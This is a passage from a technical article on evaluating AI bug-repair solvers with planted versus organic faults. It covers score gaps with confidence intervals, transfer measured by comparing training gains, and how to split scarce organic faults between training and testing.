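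Both models faced the same cases, so general difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-5's gap is so much larger than Gemini's. GPT-5 may recognise its own habits, or it may plant the kinds of mismatch that it understands best. Neither explanation requires training on planted faults. Baumgärtner and Gurevych advise using the real cases to judge how good a model is and the planted ones only to rank models. Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.94 across the 22 models they tested. But even if planted cases rank models well, training a model on them may not improve it on real ones.

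Given only the code and not the paper, the eight best models also found more of the planted mismatches than the real ones, averaging 36% and 21% respectively. Some of these finds could be legitimate, since many projects summarise the paper in their documentation. Memory of the papers probably helps as well, because most models did worst on papers from 2025, which are largely newer than their training data.

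Organic projects are also hard to grade because they can contain faults that are missing from the answer key. Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 70 mismatches that GPT-5 reported in 20 papers but that were not in the key. Sixty were real. A developer who counts every unlisted fault as a false alarm would underrate a good solver.

*Tricky²* contains programs with a human bug, programs with a bug planted by a model, and programs with both. In a small trial with 45 programs of each kind, a model repaired the mixed programs least often, and it repaired none of the 15 mixed programs in C++. Granger and colleagues suggest that the two bugs interact, but a mixed program would be harder to repair fully even without an interaction, because the model has to fix both bugs. A model that fixes each kind half the time would fully repair only a quarter of mixed programs. Zero successes in 15 is also compatible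 with a true repair rate of up to about 20%. The trial gives no clear sign that human bugs are harder to repair than planted ones.

### From a gap in scores to a comparison of gains

Suppose a trained solver repairs 80% of 40 planted faults and 50% of 40 organic ones. The gap is 30 points, and its approximate 95% confidence interval is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

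With *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₂ = 0.5 and 40 tasks in each set, the interval is 0.30 ± 0.20, or about 10 to 50 points. (Newcombe's method, which Mahmud and colleagues use, is more accurate for small samples and gives 9 to 48.) The solver almost certainly does worse on these organic faults, but the gap could be modest or very large.

Even a precisely measured gap between the solver's performance on planted and organic faults would not show that it relies on signs of planting, because organic faults may be harder. Comparing how much training improves performance on each kind of fault addresses much of this problem.

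| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| Organic faults | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

The untrained model found the two sets about equally hard, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why the gains differ. Transfer, measured as the organic gain divided by the planted gain, is 10/50, or 20%. If the starting rates were far apart, comparing gains in points would be misleading, and the developer could compare odds instead. Here the odds of a repair rise about ninefold on planted faults (from 0.43 to 4) and 1.6-fold on organic ones (from 0.33 to 0.54).

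With 40 tasks, the organic gain is uncertain. A rise from 25% to 35% means going from 10 repairs to 14. If the solver repairs five faults that it missed before and misses one that it used to repair, the margin of error on the gain is about 12 points, so the true gain could be zero. If the solver gained and lost repairs at the same rates, reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 215 tasks. More attempts at the same 40 faults would make each result depend less on luck, but would not make the set of faults more representative.

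The comparison also does not show whether low transfer comes from planting artifacts or from fault types the solver never practised. If moving the cue and changing the injector have little effect, missing fault types are the more likely cause. Wu and colleagues' solver gained 59 points on planted single faults and 9 on SWE-bench Lite, but those two sets differ in many ways besides who made the faults.

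### Spending organic faults on training or keeping them for tests

A fault used for training no longer tests the agent fairly, so a developer with only 40 organic faults should normally keep them all for the final test. Splitting them evenly between training and testing would leave 20 for the test, and an improvement of 10 percentage points would then mean only two more repairs.

Once the test set is large enough to detect the smallest improvement that matters, further organic faults can go into training. They help most when practice on planted faults has stopped improving the solver's performance on organic ones. The two-phase bug detectors described earlier benefited from 626 real bugs, and Choi and colleagues saw an improvement with a reference set of just 50. If the solver improves about as much on organic faults as on planted ones, additional organic faults are more useful for making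 the test more precise.

The developer should divide faults between training and testing according to the weaknesses of each source. Old public fixes, which the solver may remember, can go into training, while recent faults and those from private logs should stay in the test set. All faults from one project belong in the same set, because a solver that has practised on a project knows its layout and typical mistakes. Both sets should cover the types of fault the agent will meet in use. When newer faults arrive, the developer can move the oldest test faults into training. Scoring the current solver on both the old and new test sets before the move keeps later results comparable.
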